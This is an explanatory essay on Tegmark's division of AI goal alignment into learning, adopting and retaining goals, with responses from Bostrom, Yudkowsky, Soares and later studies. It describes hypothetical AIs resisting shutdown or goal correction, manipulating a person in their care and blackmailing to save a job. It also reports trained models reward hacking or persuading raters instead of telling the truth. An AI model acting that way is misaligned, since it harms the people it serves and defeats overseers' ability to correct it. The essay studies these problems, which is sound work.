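# Tegmark's three subproblems of goal alignment: making AI learn, adopt and retain our goals

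## What Tegmark proposed and where it came from

Goal alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) to pursue the goals people want it to. In *Life 3.0*, Max Tegmark (2017) split the problem into three: making AI learn our goals, adopt them as its own, and retain them as it grows more intelligent. Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded the Future of Life Institute with four others in 2014. The nonprofit's first major aim was to bring AI safety research into the mainstream, and he wrote the book to draw general readers into the same discussion. The title refers to a stage of life that does not exist yet, which would design its own hardware as well as its "software". Humans (Life 2.0) can redesign much of their software by learning, while bacteria (Life 1.0) cannot learn during their lifetimes.

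Tegmark makes the division in chapter 7, "Goals", which follows goal-directed behaviour from physics through evolution to machines. Before he reaches alignment, he describes a case of it going wrong. Evolution shaped brains to copy genes, yet people who understand this still use contraception, because they are loyal to their feelings and have no feelings about their genes. Later in the chapter, he uses this case as a reason to doubt that an AI would keep the goals its makers gave it.

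### The terms

Tegmark defines having a goal as exhibiting goal-oriented behaviour, meaning behaviour that is easier to explain by its effect than by its cause. Newton's laws can explain the flight of a football, but the simplest explanation of the player's kick is that she wants her team to score. A heat-seeking missile also has a goal in this sense, and it threatens its target whether or not it feels anything. The definition lets Tegmark discuss machines' goals without first settling whether machines are conscious, a question he leaves for chapter 8. But defining goals by behaviour makes behaviour the main evidence for them, and a short stretch of behaviour usually fits several goals.

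An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. Tegmark's example is eating, which in evolutionary terms is instrumental to replication because an animal that starves leaves no offspring. He mostly calls these "ultimate goals" and "subgoals".

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as humans, and superintelligence is general intelligence far beyond the human level. Tegmark is most concerned with one route from AGI to superintelligence, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and the improved version improves it again. The book opens with a fictional example in which a team switches on an AI called Prometheus at nine on a Friday morning. Prometheus has finished its first redesign of itself by ten, version 5.0 is running by two in the afternoon, and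 the team puts version 10.0 to work that night. The engineers keep it off the internet, partly because they are unsure how its goals will evolve as it improves itself. Tegmark thus introduces the problem of goal retention long before the chapter where he names it.

An AI is aligned when its goals match ours. Tegmark uses "friendly AI" as a technical term for an aligned superintelligence.

### Competence without malice

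Machines already fail to do what people want. A mousetrap will close on a bare toe, and the trading programs that set off the Wall Street "flash crash" of 2010 did not understand what they were doing. Tegmark thinks greater intelligence would prevent many such failures, because they come from ignorance, but he worries about the failures that greater intelligence would make worse.

Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals. A superintelligence is therefore, by definition, much better at accomplishing its goals than humans are at accomplishing theirs, and its goals will prevail where the two conflict. He makes this argument in a section of chapter 7 that also appeared as an excerpt, *Friendly AI* (Tegmark, 2017), on the Future of Life Institute's website. There he invites doubters to download a good chess engine and try to beat it. The argument doesn't depend on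 ill will, and Tegmark writes that "the real risk with AGI isn't malice but competence". For example, people who build a hydroelectric dam don't hate the ants whose hill they flood, but they have other plans for the valley and the ants cannot stop them.

The definition implies that the more capable side wins a contest, but not that there will be one. A chess engine beats its user on the board, but the user can still close the program. Tegmark argues that a contest could arise from instrumental goals. He imagines a computer game in which a robot scores points only for saving sheep from a wolf. The robot does better if it avoids the bomb on its path, since a destroyed robot saves no sheep. It also does better if it explores, because there may be a shorter way to the pasture, and if it picks up the potion that makes it faster and the gun that stops the wolf. Nobody gave it the goal of surviving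 or acquiring things, but doing both helps it save sheep. Similarly, a superintelligence whose only goal was to play Go as well as possible would have reason to turn the solar system into a computer, whatever happened to the people living there. Unlike the chess engine, it would also resist being switched off.

Tegmark accepts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's final goals can be independent of its intelligence. A sufficiently intelligent machine would therefore not necessarily arrive at decent goals unaided. Designers can already give machines opposite goals. Most chess programs play to win, but some compete in tournaments where the aim is to lose. So the case for worrying about alignment rests on three claims besides the definition: that someone builds a superintelligence, that its goals are ambitious enough to generate the dangerous subgoals,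 and that intelligence does not by itself produce good goals. Tegmark limits the second claim to "almost all" goals and grants that a machine whose sole goal was to destroy itself would do so.

### The three subproblems

Tegmark divides the problem of goal alignment into "making AI learn our goals", getting it to adopt them, and getting it to retain them.

One of Tegmark's examples, a robot that looks after a retired man, shows how an AI can fail at any one of the three subproblems while succeeding at the other two.

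To learn the man's goals, the robot has to work out why he does things, not just record what he does and says. Instructions alone are a poor guide. Tegmark describes a passenger who asks a self-driving car to get him to the airport as fast as possible and arrives covered in vomit and chased by helicopters. The car did exactly what he asked, but people leave most of their preferences unsaid because they think them obvious. The robot therefore needs a detailed model of the world to interpret a request. It also needs a way to encode goals and a way to find which set of goals best fits the behaviour it observes. Suppose the robot fails at this part but succeeds at the other two. When the man says after a bad fall that he never wants to fall again, it keeps him in bed. It has fully adopted the goal it inferred and will retain it through later upgrades, but it has misunderstood what he wanted.

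To adopt the man's goals, the robot must pursue them as well as know them. Tegmark illustrates the difference with a voter who knows what a disliked politician wants but does not want it. Suppose the robot knows that the man would rather risk a fall than give up his garden, and that he looks forward to the nurse's visits. But its final goal is to reduce the hours of paid care that its operator has to provide, so it uses what it knows about him to talk him out of asking for the nurse. Learning his goals well makes this failure worse, since accurate knowledge of a person is as useful for manipulating him as for helping him. Stable goals also make it worse, because the robot retains the wrong goal. Tegmark adds that people may have only a short time to install goals in a fast-improving AI, and mentions corrigibility, the property of not resisting shutdown or correction, as one way around the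 difficulty.

Retention means keeping the goals once the robot has adopted them. Suppose the robot has understood the man, made his goals its own and served him well for some years, while repeatedly rewriting its software to serve him better. After one of these revisions it no longer pursues what he wants, although it could still describe his wishes in detail. Tegmark asks how anyone could guarantee that the robot will keep its goals "no matter how much recursive self-improvement it undergoes", and he suspects that its growing understanding may itself weaken its commitment to them.

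The three subproblems form a sequence because each depends on the one before. The robot cannot deliberately adopt goals it doesn't know about, and it cannot retain goals it never adopted. Tegmark introduces each later subproblem by supposing that the earlier ones are solved and pointing out that the danger remains. Partial success is therefore of little value, and in the case of the manipulative robot it does harm.

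Tegmark calls all three subproblems unsolved, both at the end of the section and in the chapter summary, and he calls retention the "third and thorniest". For learning, he can point to inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, and for adoption, he can point to corrigibility. He offers no method for retention. He reports an argument that it will happen automatically, gives his reasons for doubting it, and concludes that nobody yet knows how to build a self-improving AI that is sure to keep human-friendly goals, "or even whether it's possible". He advises starting work on all three long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

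Tegmark leaves the question of what "our goals" means to the next section of the chapter, "Ethics: Choosing Goals". In the robot example, the retired man wants his garden, his daughter may want him safe indoors, and the company that supplies the robot has its own interests. An engineer could solve all three subproblems for any one of them without settling whose goals the robot should have.

### Sources and restatements

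Tegmark credits the term "friendly AI" to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom he calls a pioneer of AI safety. An endnote in the book says Yudkowsky had considered aligning AI with our "coherent extrapolated volition" rather than our present goals. This is roughly what an idealized version of us would want if we knew more and thought faster. According to Tegmark, Yudkowsky began criticizing the idea soon after publishing it in 2004, because it was hard to implement and might not converge on anything well defined. Doubt about what "our goals" refers to therefore predates Tegmark's three subproblems.

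The argument about subgoals comes from "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), in which the physicist and AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that some features of a superintelligent AI's behaviour are predictable almost regardless of its final goals. Bostrom reviewed and developed the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). One of the predicted subgoals is keeping one's present goals, since an agent that lost them would be less likely to achieve them. Tegmark describes this as a cornerstone of the friendly-AI vision of Yudkowsky and others, in which a self-improving AI that has learned and adopted our goals will try its best to stay friendly forever. On that account, learning and adoption are the hard parts, and retention largely follows from them. Tegmark instead lists retention as a separate problem, and the hardest, which puts him at odds with the people from whom he took most of the framework.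 He doesn't attribute the three-way split to anyone.

He returned to the future of AI in a 2018 TED talk and in a chapter for *Possible Minds* (2019), a collection of essays edited by John Brockman, his literary agent. The talk, transcribed in Amara's *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, compares AI to a rocket, which needs power, steering and a destination. Tegmark credits the comparison to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Alignment belongs under steering. The talk also repeats the competence argument, using the West African black rhino instead of ants. Humans drove the rhino to extinction without hating it, because they were smarter and had different goals.

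The three subproblems take up only part of a sentence. People must work out how to make machines "understand our goals, adopt our goals and retain our ...". The change from "learn" to "understand" probably matters little, since the book already uses "understand" for the result of successful learning. The loss of the explanations matters more, because a listener gets no account of how an AI could manage one subproblem and fail at another, and no hint that retention is the hardest.

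In the talk, Tegmark's next words are "And whose goals should these be, anyway?", a question that the book defers. Here he moves from steering to destination, dividing the two topics at the same point as the book but going straight on to the second. A little later he mentions colleagues who would accept AI replacing humanity, provided the machines were worthy descendants. In Amara's transcript, he replies by asking how we would know that the AIs "have adopted our best values" and were not unconscious zombies tricking us into anthropomorphizing them.

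## Does an AI that knows our goals also adopt them?

### Learning goals from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers supply a reward function, which scores outcomes, and the machine learns to act in ways that score well. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine watches someone act and looks for the reward function that would explain the behaviour. Tegmark gives the example of a firefighter who runs into a burning building and saves a baby boy. She may have wanted to rescue him, to get warm or to get some exercise. An AI that knew nothing else about firefighters, fires and babies could not tell which.

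Some invented numbers show how it could find out. Suppose the AI starts by giving each of the three explanations a probability of 1/3. All three predict equally well that she would run in, so the rescue teaches the AI nothing and the probabilities stay where they were. Then, on a freezing day, she stays outside a burning building that she knows to be empty. If she goes into fires to save people, this is what one would expect, so the rescue explanation gives it a probability of 0.9. If she were after warmth or exercise she would probably have gone in, so those explanations give it 0.1 each. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability that the explanation gave to the event, then divides by the total:

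rescue: (1/3 × 0.9) ÷ (1/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.1) = 0.9 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 0.82

The probabilities of the warmth and exercise explanations fall to 0.09 each. A second such day would raise the probability of the rescue explanation to about 0.98. The AI learns only when the explanations predict different things, which is why Tegmark's hope depends on showing it many people in many situations, in life or in films and books.

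Some ambiguities remain after any number of observations. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. If the firefighter cares about nothing, all actions are equally good, so whatever she does is optimal. Assigning probabilities to her choices helps, because an indifferent person would go in or stay out at random. Under that explanation, each choice has a probability of only 0.5, so the explanation becomes less likely every time she acts consistently.

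Errors in planning are harder to handle. The numbers above assume that the firefighter is fairly good at getting what she wants. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that an observer cannot tell a person's goals from her mistakes by behaviour alone. A firefighter who wanted the boy to die, but always chose the worst way to bring that about, would behave exactly like one who wanted him to live and always chose the best way to save him. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help much, since the perverse one is about as simple. So an AI needs some assumptions about how people go wrong before it can learn what they want. Without them, it might conclude that a smoker who keeps failing to quit doesn't want to.

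People could instead label examples of good and bad outcomes and let the machine generalize. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Nate Soares (2015) illustrates the risk with an old parable about a program that learned to spot tanks hidden in woods. It did very well until someone tried it on new pictures. The photographers had taken the pictures with tanks on a cloudy day and the ones without on a sunny day, and the program had learned to recognize the weather. Similarly, a system that learned from examples of happy people might give its highest rating to cheap robots that imitate happiness, because nobody had included such robots in the examples and labeled them worthless. Soares suggests that a safe learner would have to notice which cases its examples don't settle and ask people about them. He considers this an open problem, since the system might spend weeks asking about irrelevant details,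 such as wind patterns, before asking whether the people need to have brains.

The same ambiguity makes it hard to tell which goal a machine has adopted. In *Machines learning values* (2020), the philosopher Steve Petersen discusses a frog that snaps at a small metal ball flying past. Its behaviour fits the goal of catching flies, food, or any small dark moving thing. Petersen argues that richer senses and more varied behaviour would rule out some of these candidates. A frog that moved to another pond when it kept catching metal would more plausibly be after flies. This suggests that a few well-behaved answers from an AI are weak evidence of its goals, and that its behaviour across many different situations is better evidence.

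### The value-loading window

Tegmark calls getting a machine to adopt human goals the value-loading problem, and he thinks it is harder than the moral education of children. While an AI is much less capable than its makers, they can switch it off and rewrite its goals whenever they like, but it cannot yet understand the goals they want to give it. Once it is much more capable than they are, it may understand those goals perfectly and refuse to let anyone install them. The makers' chance comes between these stages, when the AI can understand their goals and still lets them change its own. Children spend years at the stage where their parents can still persuade them, but Tegmark thinks an AI might pass through it in days or hours.

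The figure of days or hours depends on fast recursive self-improvement. If the same growth took ten years, developers would have ten years to try things, and the window would be much less alarming. Tegmark also treats understanding and power as arriving together. An AI might understand people well long before it could resist them, in which case the window would be long even if the last stage of growth were quick.

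The window closes only if an AI with the wrong goals would resist correction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and where Soares wrote his paper, expects that it would. MIRI's 2025 position statement, *The Problem*, argues that a capable AI would treat a change to its goals as another obstacle, which is Omohundro's argument for why an AI would keep its present goals. MIRI concludes that developers cannot count on improving an AI's goals step by step if the AI becomes powerful before its goals are right.

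### Corrigibility as an alternative

Corrigibility would remove the deadline for installing our goals. Tegmark writes that if developers could build an early AI that did not care whether they shut it down or changed its goals, they could let it become superintelligent, then install their goals, try it out, and start again whenever they disliked the results.

Soares explains why a system that learns values would not automatically have this property. Suppose it currently prefers the world full of happiness-imitating robots, and it correctly predicts that more training examples would lower that world's rating and lead to fewer robots. If it can also edit its own code, its highest-rated action may be to delete the code that learns from examples. Being built to learn gives it no reason to value learning. Programmers could try to protect that code, but Soares doubts this would work once the system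 could model and modify itself. He wrote in 2015 that no complete proposal for a corrigible system existed.

In *Corrigibility*, from the same year, Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues proposed that a corrigible system should do more than tolerate an off switch. It should also avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers, keep its safety mechanisms working, and pass them on to any new systems it builds. One design they examined adjusts the system's rewards so that it expects the same score whether or not someone presses the switch. Such a system has no reason to prevent the press, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working or to build successors that obey it.

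Developers are now trying to write rules that make their models accept correction and shutdown. The constitution that the AI company Anthropic has published for its Claude models gives priority to not undermining human oversight. A model may object openly, but it should not use deception or sabotage to avoid correction or shutdown. A written rule does not remove the original difficulty, because a model could know that it should accept shutdown without being disposed to do so.

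*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* proposes an alternative to both corrigibility and full adoption of our goals. Much of the safety would come from AIs that reject options for rogue behaviour, as a principled person refuses to steal, whether or not they care about the same long-term outcomes as people do. Developers would still have to instil this disposition, but that would be less to instil than the full set of our goals.

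### The case for two separate problems

Tegmark's example of a disliked politician shows that a person can know someone's goals, and even face a determined effort at persuasion, without adopting them. Soares argues that a creation can likewise know its maker's goals without sharing them. His example, which Tegmark also uses elsewhere in his chapter, is that humans use contraception even though they know evolution selected them for reproduction. Soares infers that an AI must be motivated by its makers' intentions as well as clever enough to work them out.

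These examples show that it is possible to know someone's goals without caring about them, but not that this is likely in a machine whose makers are trying to prevent it. Showing that requires an account of where a machine's goals come from. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) offer one for neural networks in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They argue that a very capable model may understand what its developers wanted without adopting it, because the model does not choose its own goals. A training algorithm adjusts the network towards whatever scores well, with some bias towards simple solutions, and does not favour a goal just because the developers had it in mind.

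Ngo and colleagues therefore expect models to acquire goals that correlate with reward, and several goals may correlate with it equally well. In one experiment they cite, an agent earned rewards for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. Boxes outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the experimenters made keys more plentiful than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need. The agent didn't know what its designers intended, so this is an example of training instilling the wrong goal, not of a machine ignoring a goal it knew to be right.

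When people supply the rewards, a better understanding of those people could improve a model's performance in training without moving its goals any closer to what they want. Many developers have people rate a model's answers and then train the model to give answers they rate highly. If the raters hold some false beliefs, a model that aims to convince them will get higher ratings than one that aims to tell the truth, and the better it understands them, the better it can convince them. Ngo and colleagues give an early example in which a simulated claw that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

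MIRI adds that passing a test of ethics is not the same as having human values. It argues that current training works on observable behaviour, and that developers have no method for putting a particular goal into a network or checking that it is there. If nobody can check, we cannot conclude from a model's good behaviour that it has adopted our goals, or from its training alone that it has not.

### The case that learning leads to adoption

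Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that an AI that learns a complicated goal may also adopt it. Nobody can write out a complicated final goal in advance. Even "maximize paperclips" leaves open whether staples or clips too small to hold paper count, so an AI would have to learn what its final goal is. Petersen argues that it could start with a vague goal and make it more specific by looking for coherence among all its beliefs and aims, as people do when they try to work out what would make them happy. This is meant to answer the objection that learning needs a standard of success, and that any standard the AI used to correct its final goal would have been its real final goal all along.

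Petersen then argues that an AI seeking coherent goals would also take other people's goals into account. An agent that plans ahead has to cooperate with its future selves. For software that can copy and rewrite itself, there is no sharp line between future selves and descendants, or between past selves and ancestors, and its ancestors include its human designers. The AI would therefore include their purposes among those it was trying to make coherent, and would work out that people want paperclips to hold paper together. The designers took some of their purposes from other people, so the same reasoning extends to humanity at large. Petersen thinks that reasoning impartially over everyone's goals is close to ethical reasoning.

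He estimates about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, except when their goals are simple enough to program directly, such as making one exactly specified type of paperclip. The weakest step in the argument seems to be the one from ancestors' purposes to one's own. Children often want something other than what they know their parents hoped for, and this isn't obviously incoherent.

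Petersen reports a reply from Bostrom, who imagines an AI with the goal of realizing whatever values someone has described in a sealed envelope. As the AI finds out about the writer, its beliefs about the goal change, but the goal itself was fixed from the start. Petersen is willing to say that this AI learns a final goal. Whatever it learns about the envelope's contents immediately guides what it does, but only because someone has already given it the goal of doing what the envelope says. Similarly, an inverse reinforcement learner acts on the reward function it infers only if its designers make it pursue that function. Otherwise, it has an accurate theory of what people want but hasn't adopted their goals.

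### What language models changed

The dispute now applies to real systems, because language models learn about human values from human writing. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that these models do not separate knowledge from values at all. A model continues a text with words that are likely to follow, and those likelihoods depend on the values of the people who wrote its training data. Given the opening "Killing innocent people is", it will almost certainly not continue with approval. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis, which treats goals as independent of intelligence, does not apply to such models.

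But the likely continuation of a text depends on what precedes it. After the opening lines of a villain's speech, the likely next line is villainous. Heylighen accepts that models need further training to refuse harmful requests, and that a model trying to save a user's job might resort to blackmail. He also says that models have "acquired preferences" but no inherent values or goals. If so, they have no hidden aim that competes with ours, which is reassuring, but they haven't adopted our goals in Tegmark's sense either. More practically, he argues that developers watch models more closely than anyone watches people and can retrain them more easily when they repeat a mistake.

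Matthew Barnett made an earlier and more careful version of the optimistic case in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He argued that MIRI had expected trouble with writing down a function that rates how good any outcome is, roughly as well as an ordinary person could. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could already do something close to this when asked, in a form that people could read and check. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI to be unable to understand them. In a comment a year later, he put more weight on behaviour, noting that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them, whereas older thought experiments had imagined machines following instructions to absurd extremes.

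Barnett suspects that MIRI expected machines to understand language only shortly before they reached general intelligence, too late for anyone to use that understanding to align them. Rob Bensinger of MIRI granted that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such good language skills so early. Tegmark's window opens when an AI can understand our goals. If models reached that point while developers could still retrain them at will, the window opened sooner than he assumed, though that does not settle when it closes.

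Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting something as complicated as human values into an AI's preferences, and that predicting approval did little to help. Barnett objected that Yudkowsky was answering a claim he had not made. Other participants discussed what a readable judge of outcomes would be good for. One pointed out that "phone a stranger and ask what is good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Another answered that a stranger is slow and lacks the context, whereas a language model could be part of the AI that makes the decisions.

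The most useful reply was that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including the wrong ones, so the outcome depends on whether training reaches the intended goal more readily than its rivals. This fits the account by Ngo and colleagues, who also cite models that learned to write text that an automatic judge scored very highly but human readers rated badly. Even a judge as good as an average person may therefore fail as a training target, because training rewards the model for finding the cases the judge gets wrong.

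In response, critics of MIRI reasonably asked how anyone knows that a language model only predicts human preferences and does not hold them. Two studies from 2026 bear on this question, though only indirectly, by comparing the values that models state with the ones they act on.

### Stated values and chosen actions

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, on matters from careers to marriage. For each request, two language models wrote possible actions expressing ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, achievement and benevolence. The researchers turned these into 15,000 questions with four options each. Ten models, five American and five Chinese, answered the questions and a standard questionnaire about their values. The researchers also recruited 55 people for a shorter version and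 kept the 47 who passed enough attention checks.

The values that models claimed on the questionnaire matched the values behind their choices only weakly, with a correlation of 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match. For people it was 0.41. Each figure compares scores on just ten values, so the difference between models and people means little. The weak match doesn't show that the models have no values, since people show much the same gap. The models' pattern of choices was stable. The choices of any two models correlated at 0.99 or above, and rewording the questions changed their choices less than it changed their questionnaire answers. Tegmark defines goals by behaviour, so on his definition the choices are the better guide.

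A second experiment came closer to separating knowing a value from adopting it. Huang and colleagues asked four of the models to pick the action that best fitted a given value, and they chose correctly 88.7% of the time on average. The researchers then told them to answer as a person who strongly held that value. Accuracy fell, most of all for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lost 3.9% on average and 6.6% on questions about achievement. When the researchers counted only questions that a model got right the first time, accuracy fell by as much as 10%.

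Role-playing is a weak test of whether a model has adopted a goal. A model that plays an ambitious person is doing what the user asked, so if it is pursuing any goal, that goal is to follow the instruction. A perfect score would show that the model could imitate the value, but not how it behaves when nobody mentions ambition. The drop is also hard to interpret, because someone who prizes achievement does not choose the most ambitious option in every quarrel with a spouse, and a model that played the part realistically would lose marks for not doing so. For adoption in the sense that matters for alignment, the goal would have to guide the model's behavior without prompting, across many tasks, and when another course of action was more rewarding.

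Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested whether reasoning about values first would bring a model's advice closer to its stated values. Their framework, VALDI, has 4,941 scenarios in which someone asks for guidance. A model first selects which of Schwartz's ten values the advice should encourage or discourage. It then writes its advice twice, once directly and once after four written steps of reasoning, and a separate model labels the values expressed in the advice.

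On 500 of the scenarios, reasoning lowered the agreement in three of the four models. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.453 to 0.415, on a scale where 1 is full agreement and random labels score about 0.30. The scores of two small open models, from Meta and Alibaba, fell slightly more, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash improved from 0.477 to 0.498. These low scores exaggerate the gap somewhat, because the judging model agreed only moderately well with human annotators and because advice that doesn't mention a value counts as neutral towards it. However, the same judge scored the direct and reasoned answers, so these flaws don't explain the decline. The decline is slight evidence against the hope that reasoning about values will lead an AI to act on them, although the one model that improved was also the newest.

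Rakshit and colleagues also tried to close the gap with a set of auditing programs that compared a model's output with a target list of values and corrected it. Correcting the finished advice worked better than correcting the reasoning that led to it. This is useful to a developer who only needs good advice, but editing the advice doesn't make the model that wrote it any more committed to the values.

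## Would a self-improving AI keep the goals it was given?

### The argument for automatic retention

Suppose an AI has adopted our goals and can now rewrite its own code. Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that a capable AI would normally keep its goals, because it can only judge a change of goal by the goals it already has. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe an AI that makes paperclips and considers making thumbtacks instead. Its only goal when it chooses is still to make paperclips, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, and will probably keep the old one.

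Tegmark's sheep-saving robot would keep its goal because doing so saves more sheep, which is also why it avoids the bomb. Suppose it saves ten sheep a day, and someone offers it an upgrade that would double its speed but make it indifferent to sheep. It could then save twenty a day, but it would save none because it would no longer try. A robot whose only goal is to save sheep would therefore refuse the upgrade, though it would accept one that doubled its speed without changing its goal. Tegmark makes the same point about people by asking who would accept a brain implant that raised their IQ but made them want to kill their loved ones.

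Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this motive goal-content integrity and applies it only to final goals. An agent should change its instrumental goals whenever it learns something relevant. The robot, for example, would stop looking for the potion if it found a quicker way to the pasture. Bostrom thinks software agents may value keeping their goals more than surviving, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy disappears, provided the others have the same goals.

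The argument applies only if the agent has an explicit goal that governs its decisions and lets it compare possible futures. The agent also has to predict how a modification will affect its goals, since the robot would install the harmful upgrade if it foresaw only the extra speed. Finally, the agent itself must decide whether to make the modification. When developers retrain a model, the argument implies at most that a capable model would try to stop them.

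Even an agent that meets these conditions may have reasons to change its final goals. According to Bostrom, it might do so to win the trust of others who can see its goals, or because others have preferences about what those goals are. It might want to become more compassionate. It might also delete a part of its goals that almost never affects its choices and takes a lot of resources to store. In all these cases the agent still judges the change by its present goals, as the argument assumes.

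### Tegmark's case against it

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper published three years before the book, Tegmark (2014) argues that the incentive to retain goals conflicts with the incentive to understand the world better. People become more intelligent as they grow up, but they don't always keep their childhood goals, and he sees no evidence that such changes stop above some level of intelligence. In the book, he asks how many adults still want to watch *Teletubbies*. This example is weak evidence about final goals, since a child may watch the programme because it is fun, and adults still want to have fun.

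Tegmark's stronger point is that an AI that comes to understand the world better could discover that its goal is meaningless. He imagines an AI whose goal is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. At first it encourages compassion and church attendance. Then it comes to understand people completely in scientific terms and discovers that souls do not exist. He thinks the same could happen to other goals that seem clear to us now, such as making human life as meaningful as possible.

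A better understanding of itself might also make the AI lose interest in its goal. Tegmark again uses the example of contraception. He explains that brains could not calculate which action would leave the most descendants, so they evolved to rely on rough substitutes, such as a desire for sex and a taste for sweet things. These worked well enough in the environment where people evolved. Today people use contraception and drink diet soda, and few are eager to become sperm or egg donors, although donating would spread their genes efficiently. Tegmark suspects that an AI might likewise come to find protecting human values banal and look for loopholes in its programming.

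In the book, Tegmark also asks the reader to imagine being a robot built by ants. The robot shares the ants' goals, helps them build better anthills, and improves itself until it reaches human intelligence. Tegmark doubts that it would spend the rest of its days on anthills.

In the 2014 paper, Tegmark also questions whether a final goal for the whole future can be well defined. A chess program's goal is clear because the game has rules and an end. A complete goal for the universe would have to rank every possible arrangement of its particles, and most of these contain no people, planets or stars, so our preferences give little guidance. Physics offers some quantities that an AI could maximize and that would always be well defined, such as entropy or the computing capacity of the universe, but Tegmark sees no reason to expect that maximizing any of them would keep people alive. He concludes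 that nobody has yet found a final goal that is both definable and desirable.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied to a draft of the paper in a September 2014 email, which Tegmark published with his permission. Yudkowsky called the soul example an ontological crisis, a term he credited to Peter de Blanc. Such a crisis occurs when an AI's goal assigns value to things in its model of the world, and the model that best fits the evidence no longer contains those things.

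Yudkowsky pointed out that the AI need not give up its goal when this happens. If it is not quite certain that souls don't exist, it may base most of its choices on the unlikely possibility that they do. Suppose it gives souls a probability of 0.01 and is choosing between an act that would save 1,000 of them, if they exist, and an act that would save 200:

first act: 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 souls expected

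second act: 0.01 × 200 = 2 souls expected

The AI chooses the first act, as it would have when it was sure that souls exist. If the probability fell to one in a million, the first act would still be worth five times as much as the second. The two acts would tie, and the goal would stop guiding the AI, only if the probability were exactly zero. So the goal is stable, but the behaviour is useless because the AI devotes itself to saving things that almost certainly don't exist. Tegmark's example therefore shows that an AI may keep its goal without doing its makers any good, not that it would abandon the goal.

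To avoid such crises, Yudkowsky proposed that an AI learn what people value through everyday concepts such as "human", rather than have its goals defined in terms of a particular physics. The AI would also have a method for attaching those concepts to a new picture of the world. People still understood what it means to be happy after they discovered that brains consist of neurons. He expected such an AI to be difficult to build but saw no contradiction in the idea.

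Wei Dai, another participant in the online discussion, doubted that people have a general ability to resolve ontological crises. If they don't, designers have no human method to copy and must first solve a hard philosophical problem. Tegmark replied that it depends on what counts as a solution. He accepted that de Blanc's corridor example arguably has a clear best answer. But if a discovery shows that a goal was confused from the start, as with souls, he thought there might be no behaviour that deserved to be called a solution. Someone else suggested there would be too many solutions. There may be several ways to match "myself" and "others" to arrangements of particles, and the original goal does not determine which to use. In that case, the AI could keep its goal faithfully and still have to make a choice its makers never considered.

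Yudkowsky also rejected the comparison with genes. Natural selection, which does not plan or predict, produced creatures that want sex. It never put the goal of spreading genes into human minds, so people who use contraception are not abandoning a goal they once held. An agent also does not have to follow its rules of thumb when they conflict with its goal. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, assigned a value to keeping its queen but would sacrifice it for checkmate.

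This reply also counts against the ant example. Readers who imagine themselves as the robot give it human curiosity and boredom, but a robot that wanted only better anthills would have no reason to look for more sophisticated pursuits. However, the comparison with evolution does fit the way developers now make AI if training leaves a network with goals that merely correlate with reward, as Ngo and colleagues expect. Such an AI might disregard our goals once it understood them, as people disregard the "goal" of their genes, but the reason would be that it had never adopted them.

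Yudkowsky's claim about retention was weaker than the guarantee Tegmark attributes to the friendly-AI vision. He expected most AIs that avoid destroying themselves to settle eventually on coherent goals, once they could predict precisely what changing their code would do. Before that, he did not expect an AI to preserve its values. It might be a jumble of heuristics or trained habits, and the first part of it to reason well about code might take over the rest. He called getting an AI safely through this stage a big part of the problem. Tegmark did not expect early AIs to keep their goals automatically either, and he doubted that even a very intelligent AI would.

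Tegmark wrote back that he agreed with Yudkowsky's points. Three years later, *Life 3.0* nonetheless repeated the comparison with genes almost word for word.

### Reasons to change a goal

In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, assesses Tegmark's challenge and three others, which concern self-referential contradictions, possible objective moral truths, and the messiness of human motivation. He finds that the challenges raise real doubts about the framework's validity and scope but are "far from conclusive". He recommends caution about predictions based on the framework, while noting that no other is available for making them.

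Häggström then worked with the economist James Miller and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy on the case in which an AI changes its goals to influence others. Miller and colleagues argue that this can help the AI because other agents may respond to the goal itself. If they responded only to its behavior, a paperclip maker could behave differently to get more paperclips and still keep its goal. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one visibly changes its goals so that it would hate to receive less than $80, the other will probably settle for $20. But if both make the same change, neither gets anything.

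Changing its goals helps an AI only if other agents can at least partly observe the change and their reactions matter. An AI that quickly became far more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to bargain by changing its goals. Miller and colleagues think an AI among many evenly matched rivals might give up almost all of its original goal to survive.

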